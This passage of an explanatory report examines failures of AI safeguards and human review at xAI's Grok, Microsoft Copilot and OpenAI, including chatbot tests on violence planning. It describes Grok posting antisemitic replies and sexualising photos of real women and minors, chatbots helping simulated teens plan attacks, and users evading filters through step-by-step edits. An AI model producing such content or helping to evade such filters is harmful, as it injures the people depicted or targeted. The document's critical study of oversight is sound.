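General instructions to avoid stereotypes also have limits. Dai and colleagues tried to correct the pictures by rewriting prompts and by adjusting the generator's internal representation of those prompts. A combined score for bias and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points when they supplied the particular stereotype that a scene evokes, but by at most 2.9 when software had to look up the stereotype in a database. Much of the difficulty was in identifying the relevant stereotype, which a reviewer who knows the audience may be able to do from the picture alone.

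## Grok's hateful posts and sexualised image edits

Gemini showed each of its historical pictures only to the user who asked for it, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public. Anyone who mentions Grok's account in a post on X, the social network that xAI owns, can get a reply in the same thread, and no person approves the reply before it is published. In July 2025, some of these replies praised Hitler. From late December, users had the same account turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures.

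### The posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that Grok had improved and that users "should notice a difference", according to AP News' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025). Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI also changed the system prompt over the holiday weekend. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a chatbot receives with every request. xAI added a line instructing Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them.

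The change that xAI later blamed came afterwards, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when the company updated some code that handles posts separately from the language model. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The company singled out lines that told Grok to match the tone of a post, reply like a human and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. These lines could lead Grok to give extremist answers to extremist posts.

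Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) describes one such exchange. A user asked Grok to respond to someone who seemed to be celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok pointed out the person's Jewish surname and invoked Hitler approvingly. Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote a violent poem in Turkish about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkey banned the chatbot for insulting him.

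xAI's staff noticed undesired responses on the morning of 8 July, by the company's own account. The update was live for 16 hours, which means until about 3 p.m. Even if the staff noticed only just before noon, Grok went on posting for around three more hours.

Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025) mentions complaints from X users and from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. xAI's first announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. It added that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" since learning of the content. That wording suggests that xAI learned of at least some of the posts through complaints, and that any earlier check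 on outgoing posts was weak or missing.

xAI deleted the posts and for a while let Grok reply only with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025). On the Saturday it apologised, and it said that it had removed the old code and was publishing the new system prompt.

On the evening of 8 July, xAI also deleted the line about politically incorrect claims that it had added over the weekend, so someone there apparently suspected at the time that the line was contributing to the problem. Both changes pushed Grok in the same direction, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". In Semafor's example, though, the user asked for a response to an offensive post, and Grok introduced the antisemitism.

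### Edits to photographs of real people

Grok's image-editing feature arrived on X on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. A user could reply to a photograph posted by a woman they did not know and tell Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture in the thread, where she and her followers could see it.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that making and spreading a sexualised image of someone used to take four steps: finding a suitable program, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and publishing it. On X, users could do all of this with one short reply.

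Paul Bouchaud of the non-profit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) reports that about 95% were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the writer was not the original poster. These figures include ordinary questions as well as picture requests. Most of the examples involving minors were of teenagers, the large majority of them girls, who had posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests. Other users then asked for sexualised or degrading versions, and Grok complied. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the pictures, so the weak controls extended beyond sexual content.

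Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (*New York Times*) that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, between 31 December and 8 January.

### How many pictures were sexualised

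The *Times* journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One identified images that included women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. People checked a selection of the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify a random sample of 20,000 images. People then checked every image that appeared to show a child, as Red Hot Cyber explains.

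| Study | Material | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images | 25 Dec – 1 Jan | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1–7 Jan | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | 29 Dec – 8 Jan | 65% sexualised anyone, or 3 million in 11 days |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images | 19 Feb – 27 Mar | About 3% sexualised a real person on request |

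The gap between 41% and 65% comes partly from the definitions. The *Times* counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center also counted men and children and treated swimwear as sexual. Neither could tell whether the people pictured had consented, so both figures estimate sexualised pictures, not abuse. Even if many pictures were wrongly counted, the number would still be very large. *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that on one day in early January, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures an hour. At that rate, Grok would have posted 43,000 pictures in less than seven hours, as many as the number of videos on one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes at its peak in 2023.

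The estimate for children is based on far fewer observations. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents 230 of the 4.6 million that Grok made in the period, which gives the published estimate of about 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Some of the 101 were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

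Fontana and colleagues' 3% comes from a later period and a much narrower definition. They counted a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok had produced one. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%. The proportion of sexualised pictures had probably dropped a good deal since January, but the two sets of figures can't show by how much.

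### What the restrictions changed

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). X did not limit the image feature until 8 January, when it restricted it to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of pictures, but subscribers could still make the same requests. About a week later, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

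Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. Outside researchers can count what Grok posts on X but cannot see what it produces in the app.

The pictures that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March therefore got past the rules already in place on X. Women, or people who looked like women, were the targets in about 81% of cases. Roughly 23% of the targets seemed to be private individuals, though the AI model that sorted them into roles was right only about half the time. Of the 839 users who obtained such pictures, 170 did so repeatedly and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for a fifth, so X could have reduced the problem noticeably by suspending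 their accounts.

In many requests, users avoided asking for nudity and instead asked for a shorter hem, a thinner fabric or a different pose. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of edit. A filter that judges each request separately can miss the combined effect of such edits. For example, a filter that blocks any edit raising a picture's harm score by more than 0.3 would allow three edits that each add 0.2, which together take a photograph from 0.1 to 0.7. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that assess the whole conversation, including the attached pictures.

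### Investigations and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the case as open in October. By then Ofcom had made no finding against X. It had narrowed the investigation to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and had set aside a separate question about children's access to pornography after X closed a gap in its age checks. Before it can fine X for a breach, Ofcom must publish provisional findings and hear the company's reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

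The regulator Ofcom has said it lacks the power to investigate the creation of images by the standalone Grok service, which X's January rule also left out. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

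California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop the sexualised image edits on 16 January, in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, a coalition of 35 attorneys general wrote to demand that the company also remove the existing pictures, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Private lawsuits followed, including a proposed class action by three minors that Mealey's reported in *Minors Sue XAI Over Grok’s Alleged Creation Of Illegal Nude Images* (2026).

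On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including Grok's developer, which had changed its name from xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states allege under consumer protection law that the companies misled people about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, as Popular AI explains in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon, so the total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Both cases were undecided in early December.

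The company replies that users deliberately got around its protections and that the authorities should prosecute them. It has brought at least three lawsuits against users, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes the first, against a man in South Carolina. Someone who asks for a sexual picture of a real child clearly deserves blame, but the company shares it, because Grok could have refused and, in the cases on X, Grok's own account published the result.

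Virginia alleges in its complaint that the company used Grok's published system prompt to instruct it to "assume good intent" and to tell it that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that a person is underage. Users requested the sexualised image edits, but if the allegation is true, the company's instructions made Grok readier to comply.

### Which checks could have worked

A test before release would have helped most in July. xAI could have run a few hundred old X posts through the updated code and had someone check the answers. Many of those posts would have needed to be hostile, because the old instructions were for Grok to match the tone of a post, so polite questions would have produced only polite answers. The company could also have switched the update on for one reply in a hundred while staff were watching, instead of for everyone late on a Monday night.

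Sampling the live replies is less certain to work when harmful ones are rare. If a fraction p of the replies is hateful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

There is no published figure for the share of Grok's replies that were hateful in July. If it was one in 1,000, a sample of 500 replies would have had only a 39% chance of including a hateful one, and a sample of 3,000 about a 95% chance. Angry users may well find hateful replies faster than a small team checking samples, since thousands of them are already reading. The drawback of relying on users is that the people who report a hateful post are often its targets.

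In January, a random sample of 20 pictures would have included about eight sexualised pictures of women, going by the *Times* figure, so reviewers would have found the problem almost at once. The company hardly needed a sample, though, because the problem was public by 3 January, and the feature stayed open to everyone for five more days. A reviewer's report would have achieved nothing unless someone was willing to switch the feature off, and the company's owner had just promoted it with a bikini picture of his own.

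At the January peak, Grok made about 489,000 images a day. Approving each one before it was posted would have taken about 489 reviewers checking 1,000 images a day each, compared with about 35 reviewers before Musk's post. The volume was this high partly because there was no review, since fewer people would ask for such pictures if they had to wait for a stranger's approval. Reviewing text would be harder. Only one in 40 Grok conversations in Fontana and colleagues' data contained a generated image, so reviewing every reply would take a far larger staff, and the delay would end Grok's usefulness in a live discussion.

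A reviewer also can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, but X can identify the account that posted it. Even without a reviewer, a rule that Grok may edit a photograph only for the person who posted it would have stopped users from directly requesting edits to other people's posted photographs, although they could still have saved a picture and uploaded a copy.

For the remaining cases, the method Fontana and colleagues used to study the problem would also work as a safeguard if a company applied it before posting. Their software flagged about 5% of the conversations with images, and a check on 200 of them suggested that it missed very little. The human annotator then rejected 42% of what it had flagged. The flagged conversations are few enough to review, but the work is unpleasant, and the researchers gave all of it to a single annotator so that fewer people would have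 to look at the pictures.

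## Microsoft Copilot: ignored warnings and raters asked about quality

Users and outside researchers exposed most of Grok's harmful output. At Microsoft, people who worked on or around the company's image tools saw harmful pictures and objected to them. An engineer with no authority over the product objected in 2024, and contractors did so in 2026. The contractors' job was to judge how well Microsoft's AI had edited a picture, even when the edit was sexual.

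### Shane Jones's tests

Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool for making pictures from prompts, used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 with safeguards added by Microsoft. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not work on the tool but tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). He described his findings in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, and attached his earlier letters and an internal post.

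Some of the worst pictures came from harmless prompts. The prompt "car accident" produced a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and several of women in lingerie sitting on or walking past a car. "Pro-choice", the usual American term for supporters of abortion rights, produced pictures of demons eating infants and Darth Vader holding a drill to a baby's head, as Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports. Both are clear cases of harm amplification, because the user asked for nothing sexual or violent.

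Jones also asked Copilot Designer for pictures of teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and it produced as many realistic ones as he wanted. He said it detected blood and widespread gun violence fairly well, but it still allowed a bloodless picture of a schoolchild with a rifle.

OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem in its October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, where it acknowledged that innocent prompts sometimes led to suggestive pictures, especially of women. That passage described an early version of the generator, and Jones argued that the version in Copilot Designer still had the fault. He told the Associated Press that the safeguards in ChatGPT, which used the same generator, already dealt with many of these problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, Microsoft could have improved its own safeguards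 without waiting for OpenAI to retrain anything. A Tom's Hardware reporter also found fewer guardrails in Microsoft's tool than in some competing ones (*Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*).

Jones sent the board more than 200 pictures, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced almost all of his scenarios. This evidence proves that Copilot Designer could produce such pictures, but it does not show how often it did. Jones wrote only that the sexualised women appeared in "some" of the car accidents. A small audit would have made his case harder to dismiss. If he had run the prompt 500 times and found a sexualised woman in 15 pictures, or 3%, he could have estimated that a user who made four pictures had about an 11% chance of seeing at least one. Microsoft could have repeated the test after each attempted fix.

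### Three months of internal warnings

In early December 2023, Jones found a way around some of DALL·E 3's safeguards and reported it to Microsoft, then to OpenAI, as Microsoft told him to. On 14 December he also published a letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL·E 3 until the company fixed it. His manager then told him Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post. Jones deleted it and says the department never explained why.

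He wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general in January. OpenAI responded that his technique did not bypass its security systems, and Microsoft said that he should "appropriately validate and test his concerns" before making them public. That may have been a fair answer to a claim about a technical loophole, but it doesn't answer the complaint about "car accident", a prompt that involved no trick.

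On 14 February, Jones posted a long warning on an internal channel for communicating with senior leaders, where it received more than 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer and repeatedly wrote to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Messages to the office's email address went to five employees. The office gave him no tracking number and, as far as he knew, had no deadline for replying. One of the product's senior leaders told him that the office did not pass reports about Copilot Designer on to the product team.

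If that is correct, an employee could follow the official procedure without ever reaching anyone able to change the product. Jones said that for cybersecurity threats, by contrast, Microsoft had a robust system of reporting, response and training.

Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 messages a day and that he had heard it lacked the resources to investigate and solve all the problems. Engadget calls these messages complaints. The Genetic Literacy Project, in a partial repost of an Ars Technica article, calls them "product feedback messages", which could include praise and requests for new features. Both versions rely on Jones, so they don't establish how many users reported harmful pictures. At three minutes per message, six or seven people could have read 1,000 messages in a day (50 hours of work), but repairing the faults would have taken much longer.

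When Microsoft would not withdraw Copilot Designer, Jones suggested two lesser steps: adding a warning and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He wrote that Microsoft did neither and continued to advertise Copilot with the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any Device." Changing an age rating requires almost no engineering, so a shortage of engineers can't explain why Microsoft left the rating unchanged. Microsoft may have thought the rating was right, or it may not have wanted to lose younger users.

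### The letters of March 2024 and the blocked prompts

On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He asked the board for independent investigations of the legal department's demand, the decision to keep marketing products with known risks, and the system for reporting AI incidents. He also pointed out that Google had just stopped Gemini from drawing people, as CNN reported.

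The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft told the Associated Press that it appreciated Jones's "effort in studying and testing our latest technology" and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. Jones had used those channels for three months and considered them the problem.

By 8 March, Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also refused to draw teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. According to The Decoder, it still produced images of Disney characters and violent car crashes.

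IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reproduces the notice shown to anyone who typed a blocked phrase. It warned that the prompt might conflict with Microsoft's policy and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. Microsoft was now threatening to suspend users who had done nothing wrong, such as a volunteer who wanted a poster for a pro-choice meeting, for a fault in its own product. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* also quotes the company as saying that it was strengthening its filters to "mitigate misuse of the system", although Jones's main complaint concerned people who weren't misusing it.

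Blocking a phrase also doesn't change the generator. A user who typed "a march for abortion rights" might still have got the demons. The block also stopped every harmless picture that "pro choice" could have produced. Checking the finished picture for violence or nudity that the user hadn't requested would have addressed the fault more directly.

Jones knew what he was looking for, recognised it and took the time to document it. He lacked only the last of the five conditions for effective review, the power to stop the product. His case largely confirms that noticing a harm is not enough, but his work did have an effect. Microsoft left Copilot Designer available during three months of private warnings, then changed it two days after his letters became public. The company may have planned some of those changes earlier, but the choice of prompts suggests it was responding to the publicity.

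Microsoft could have given reports like Jones's to a named manager who had the power to suspend a feature and had to answer within a few days. It could also have blocked a single prompt while it investigated. His case doesn't by itself justify letting any engineer withdraw a product used by millions of people. Jones might have been wrong about how common the pictures were, and another employee might object to pictures that most people find acceptable.

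Microsoft (2026) now states in its transparency note for Copilot that its operations teams review user feedback. The company also acknowledges that sexually charged images can get past its filters and that the prompt "Fatherless children" could produce images of children of only one race or ethnicity.

### How contractors compared Copilot's edits

Microsoft also pays people to look at Copilot's pictures. In *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, published by the technology site 404 Media on 28 September, Cox (2026) reported that at least hundreds of contractors were reviewing users' prompts and uploaded photographs. He had seen internal instructions, real prompts and pictures, and conversations on the contractors' message board. At least one of the companies that hired them was Prolific, which supplies human feedback to AI developers.

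TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) explains the usual task, which has four steps:

1. A user uploads a photograph and types an instruction, such as a request to add a cup to a table.
2. Copilot makes two edited versions.
3. A contractor sees the instruction, the original photograph and both edits.
4. The contractor chooses the better edit. It should carry out the instruction, leave the rest of the picture alone, have no visible defects and look good overall.

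These criteria are sensible for the cup. But contractors also received requests to shorten a woman's skirt, enlarge her breasts or put people into sexual positions. They reported fetish images of characters from children's cartoons, a request to make the singer Ariana Grande look anorexic, and a prompt that seemed intended to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls. One worker told Cox that many of the prompts were "sexual in nature and dubiously consensual".

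The contractors were not hired to flag such material. One of them complained on the message board about having to judge "what model generated the appropriate bust size". Microsoft told Cox that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct. That addresses whether Microsoft may show the pictures to contractors, but doesn't explain why a contractor who sees an apparent breach of the code should be grading the result.

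These examples come from one anonymous worker and a collection of internal documents. People are also more likely to post about upskirt photographs than about cups, so the message board can't show what share of the tasks was sexual. The problem with the criteria doesn't depend on that share.

### How a quality rating can reward harm

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks Copilot to shorten her skirt. Edit A shortens it convincingly and leaves the office behind her unchanged. Edit B barely changes the skirt and smears the desk. A contractor following the instructions has to choose edit A.

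Developers often use choices like this to train a scoring system. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each picture a score s and relates the scores to the probability that a rater will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developer can then train the generator to produce pictures that score highly.

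If A has a score of 8 and B a score of 6, raters should choose A about 88% of the time. Now suppose that raters also had to consider harm, so that

s = quality − λ × harm

where λ is the weight they give to harm. If A has a harm rating of 6, B has a harm rating of 1 and λ is 0.5, the scores become 5 and 5.5, and the probability of choosing A falls to about 38%. None of the four criteria mentions harm, which amounts to setting λ at zero. The generator then learns that a convincing sexual edit of a colleague is good work.

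Microsoft may instead use the ratings to choose between two models, for example, as the contractor's remark about bust size suggests. A model that is better at sexual edits would still win those comparisons. Filters could block such edits for ordinary users even if raters had preferred them, and Microsoft could delete the comparisons before using them. But someone would first have to identify those comparisons, and the contractors had already seen them.

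A contractor who objects can't easily correct this by choosing the worse edit. Microsoft would see only that the rater sometimes preferred edits with smeared desks, and might discount the answers as careless. When both edits are sexual, either choice favours a sexual edit.

The instructions also told contractors to "trust your intuition" and, when in doubt, to go with their first impression. A first impression is often enough to spot a hand with six fingers, but judging whether a girl is 15 or 20 takes more thought.

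Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) says that one contractor, after receiving a set of eight upskirt photographs, asked for an "unsafe content flag". TechSpot says the contractor asked for a warning. A warning before the pictures appeared would have protected the contractor. A flag, such as a button marked "unsafe, prefer neither", would have kept the comparison out of the training data and could have alerted Microsoft's safety staff. Either would cost little compared with hiring hundreds of reviewers.

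Microsoft does ask other people about harm, in safety tests described in its transparency note. Trained annotators or software score conversations collected to examine particular risks. When Microsoft develops a new test, people do the scoring first and language models take over later. These tests cover risks the company has already identified, but the contractors who compare edits see what users actually request and could be the first to notice a new kind of abuse, if anyone asked them to report it.

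### What the work costs reviewers

Contractors sometimes opened a Copilot task without knowing what it contained. One wrote "I recoiled" about material that promoted anorexia, and others mentioned what looked like an animal sacrifice. A contractor on the message board quoted Prolific's guidelines, which advise particular caution with generative AI because the people who set the tasks can't be sure what it will produce. Prolific did not give 404 Media a comment.

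Companies have known about this kind of harm for years. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled violent and sexual text, including descriptions of child sexual abuse and torture, to help OpenAI build a filter that could recognise it. The workers, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They told *Time* that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a passage.

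Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and could see professional therapists, but workers said the job's demands made it hard to attend sessions. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support.

American raters earn more but have some of the same complaints. *The Guardian* reported in September 2025 on people who rated the output of Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic, where pay started at $16 an hour. One rater said nobody had warned her about distressing content when she took the job, and that the pressure to finish each task within minutes had given her panic attacks. Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings are one of many measurements and do not directly affect its models.

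OpenAI and Google both pointed to the companies that employ the workers. An outsourcing firm controls wages and counselling, but its customer decides what the workers have to look at and can require decent conditions in the contract. Microsoft's statement about the Copilot work concerned customer data and did not mention the contractors' distress.

The Kenyan workers were at least helping to build a filter that would spare other people the same material, whereas a Copilot contractor who compares two sexual edits has to look at both and may only help the system make a better one. Microsoft could reduce the exposure by running its existing filters over the tasks first, blurring suspect pictures until a contractor chooses to view them, and letting contractors skip a task without losing pay. Better filters can't remove all the distress, though, because someone still has to examine the pictures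 that the filters can't classify with confidence.

### Whose pictures the reviewers see

The person in an uploaded photograph may not know that Copilot has it, let alone that a contractor is looking at it. "Faces are always uncensored", the anonymous worker told Cox. Microsoft tells users on its privacy page not to share images of other people without their consent, but that gives little protection to a woman whose colleague ignores it.

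Microsoft discloses on its privacy page that people may review some conversations to improve the product or investigate suspected violations, and that users can't opt out. It says it offers no opt-out because it needs to keep its services "safe and secure for everyone". Safety is a good reason to stop users who make abusive pictures from avoiding an investigation, but it hardly justifies showing a contractor somebody's family photograph to find out which edit looks nicer.

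Users can opt out of having their conversations train Microsoft's models. On its privacy page, Microsoft also promises to remove personal data and blur faces in uploaded pictures when it uses them for training. The promise doesn't cover human review, so contractors could see unblurred faces without Microsoft breaking it.

Another of Microsoft's descriptions is harder to reconcile with the contractors' accounts. *How does AI data collection work?* (2026), published in March, calls human review "rare", says it is limited to tightly controlled situations such as debugging or preventing misuse, and states that the company removes personal identifiers. An uncensored face can identify someone as easily as a name. "Rare" could still be accurate as a share of all conversations. If 300 contractors each compared 100 pairs a day, they would see 30,000 users' requests daily, which might be a tiny fraction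 of Copilot's traffic but would still include many photographs.

The two pages also differ on training. In March, Microsoft wrote that it trained its foundation models on people's prompts and files only if they explicitly opted in. Its privacy page says that it trains on conversations and uploaded pictures unless the user opts out, with exceptions for some countries and types of account. The policy may have changed, but a user who read only the March page would misunderstand the policy on the privacy page.

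Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) revealed two weeks before the Copilot report that OpenAI contractors were also reading real ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve the company's models. This work is separate from OpenAI's review of violent chats for safety. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the contractors see anonymised conversations, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Removing names gives little protection to users who have mentioned a small town, a rare illness and an employer.

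Privacy and safety can conflict here. Blurring every face would protect the people in the photographs, but a reviewer might then be unable to tell whether an edit showed a child, or whether Copilot had distorted the face. Microsoft could avoid much of this conflict by testing the quality of edits on photographs that paid volunteers had agreed to share, and showing real users' pictures only to trained safety staff when there was a reason to suspect abuse. The volunteers' photographs would be enough to test whether Copilot can make ordinary edits, such as putting a cup on a table. They would reveal little about how people misuse Copilot, because volunteers would be unlikely to send in upskirt photographs.

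## Violent chatbot conversations and the staff who reviewed them

An offensive picture does harm when somebody sees it, but when a chatbot helps a user who is planning an attack, the harm may come months later. Someone who reads the conversation in the meantime may be able to prevent it. OpenAI's staff had such a chance in June 2025, eight months before a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

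### Ten chatbots and users who seemed to plan attacks

In late 2025, CNN and the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how ten popular chatbots responded to teenagers who seemed to be planning violence. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. They wrote 18 scenarios, nine for each country, including school attacks, assassinations and bombings, Hart writes in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*.

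In each conversation, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for practical help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that the researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot. On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12% of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives some results for individual chatbots.

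| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Replika, Character.AI | Helped in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 68%, discouraged the user in 76% |

Claude accounts for most of the discouragement. If it discouraged users 76% of the time and the average across all ten chatbots was 12%, the other nine averaged only about 5%. Claude also discouraged users more often than it refused to help them, so some of its responses advised against violence but still gave some practical help.

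Character.AI, which lets users talk to role-playing characters, was the only one of the chatbots that actively encouraged violence. It did so in seven cases and also helped plan the violence in six of them. In one case, a character suggested using a gun on a health insurance executive. A notice that a content filter had been triggered appeared only afterward, too late to keep the user from reading the suggestion.

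Many of the requests for help would be harmless on their own. A new parent might ask for a map of a school. The warning signs were in the earlier messages, and Claude cited the "clear pattern" of the user's questions in one refusal. A safeguard has to account for the whole conversation, as with the step-by-step edits that users requested from Grok.

Gizmodo describes My AI as just a wrapper around ChatGPT, but My AI refused more often than ChatGPT did. If the description is right, Snapchat's own safeguards probably account for much of the difference. Shane Jones made a similar argument about DALL·E 3, which he thought was safer in ChatGPT than in Microsoft's product.

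OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model. Google said that the test used an older model and that some of Gemini's answers were appropriate. Meta said it had fixed the problem, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Character.AI cited its disclaimers and said its characters are fictional.

ChatGPT's 61% is based on 72 responses, so it could be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone. The fictional teenagers also revealed their intentions more plainly than many real attackers would. But obvious warnings should make refusal easier, so these weaknesses don't excuse a chatbot that helped nearly every time. The percentages describe products from late 2025 and are a poor guide to current ones.

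Later tests still found serious failures. In May 2026, the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and its investigators needed less than half a day to obtain detailed attack plans, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up in response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots for a different danger, that they might radicalise a user who comes to them with a grievance. Jankowicz (2026) describes its benchmark in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*

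All these tests measure what a chatbot replies, not whether the company would notice the user or what its staff would then do.

### What OpenAI's staff saw in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged extensive activity by a user who described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026). A lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Kulkarni's *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) reports that OpenAI told CBC News it had identified the account through both automated tools and human investigations.

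The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had written about such scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The Standard adds that some of them took the messages as a sign of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to make a report. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

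OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold for telling the police. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, said that the violations did not show "credible and imminent planning". The Standard quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A credible plan with no date would meet the second wording but not the first. If the second wording is the actual threshold, the leaders must have doubted that the plan was credible.

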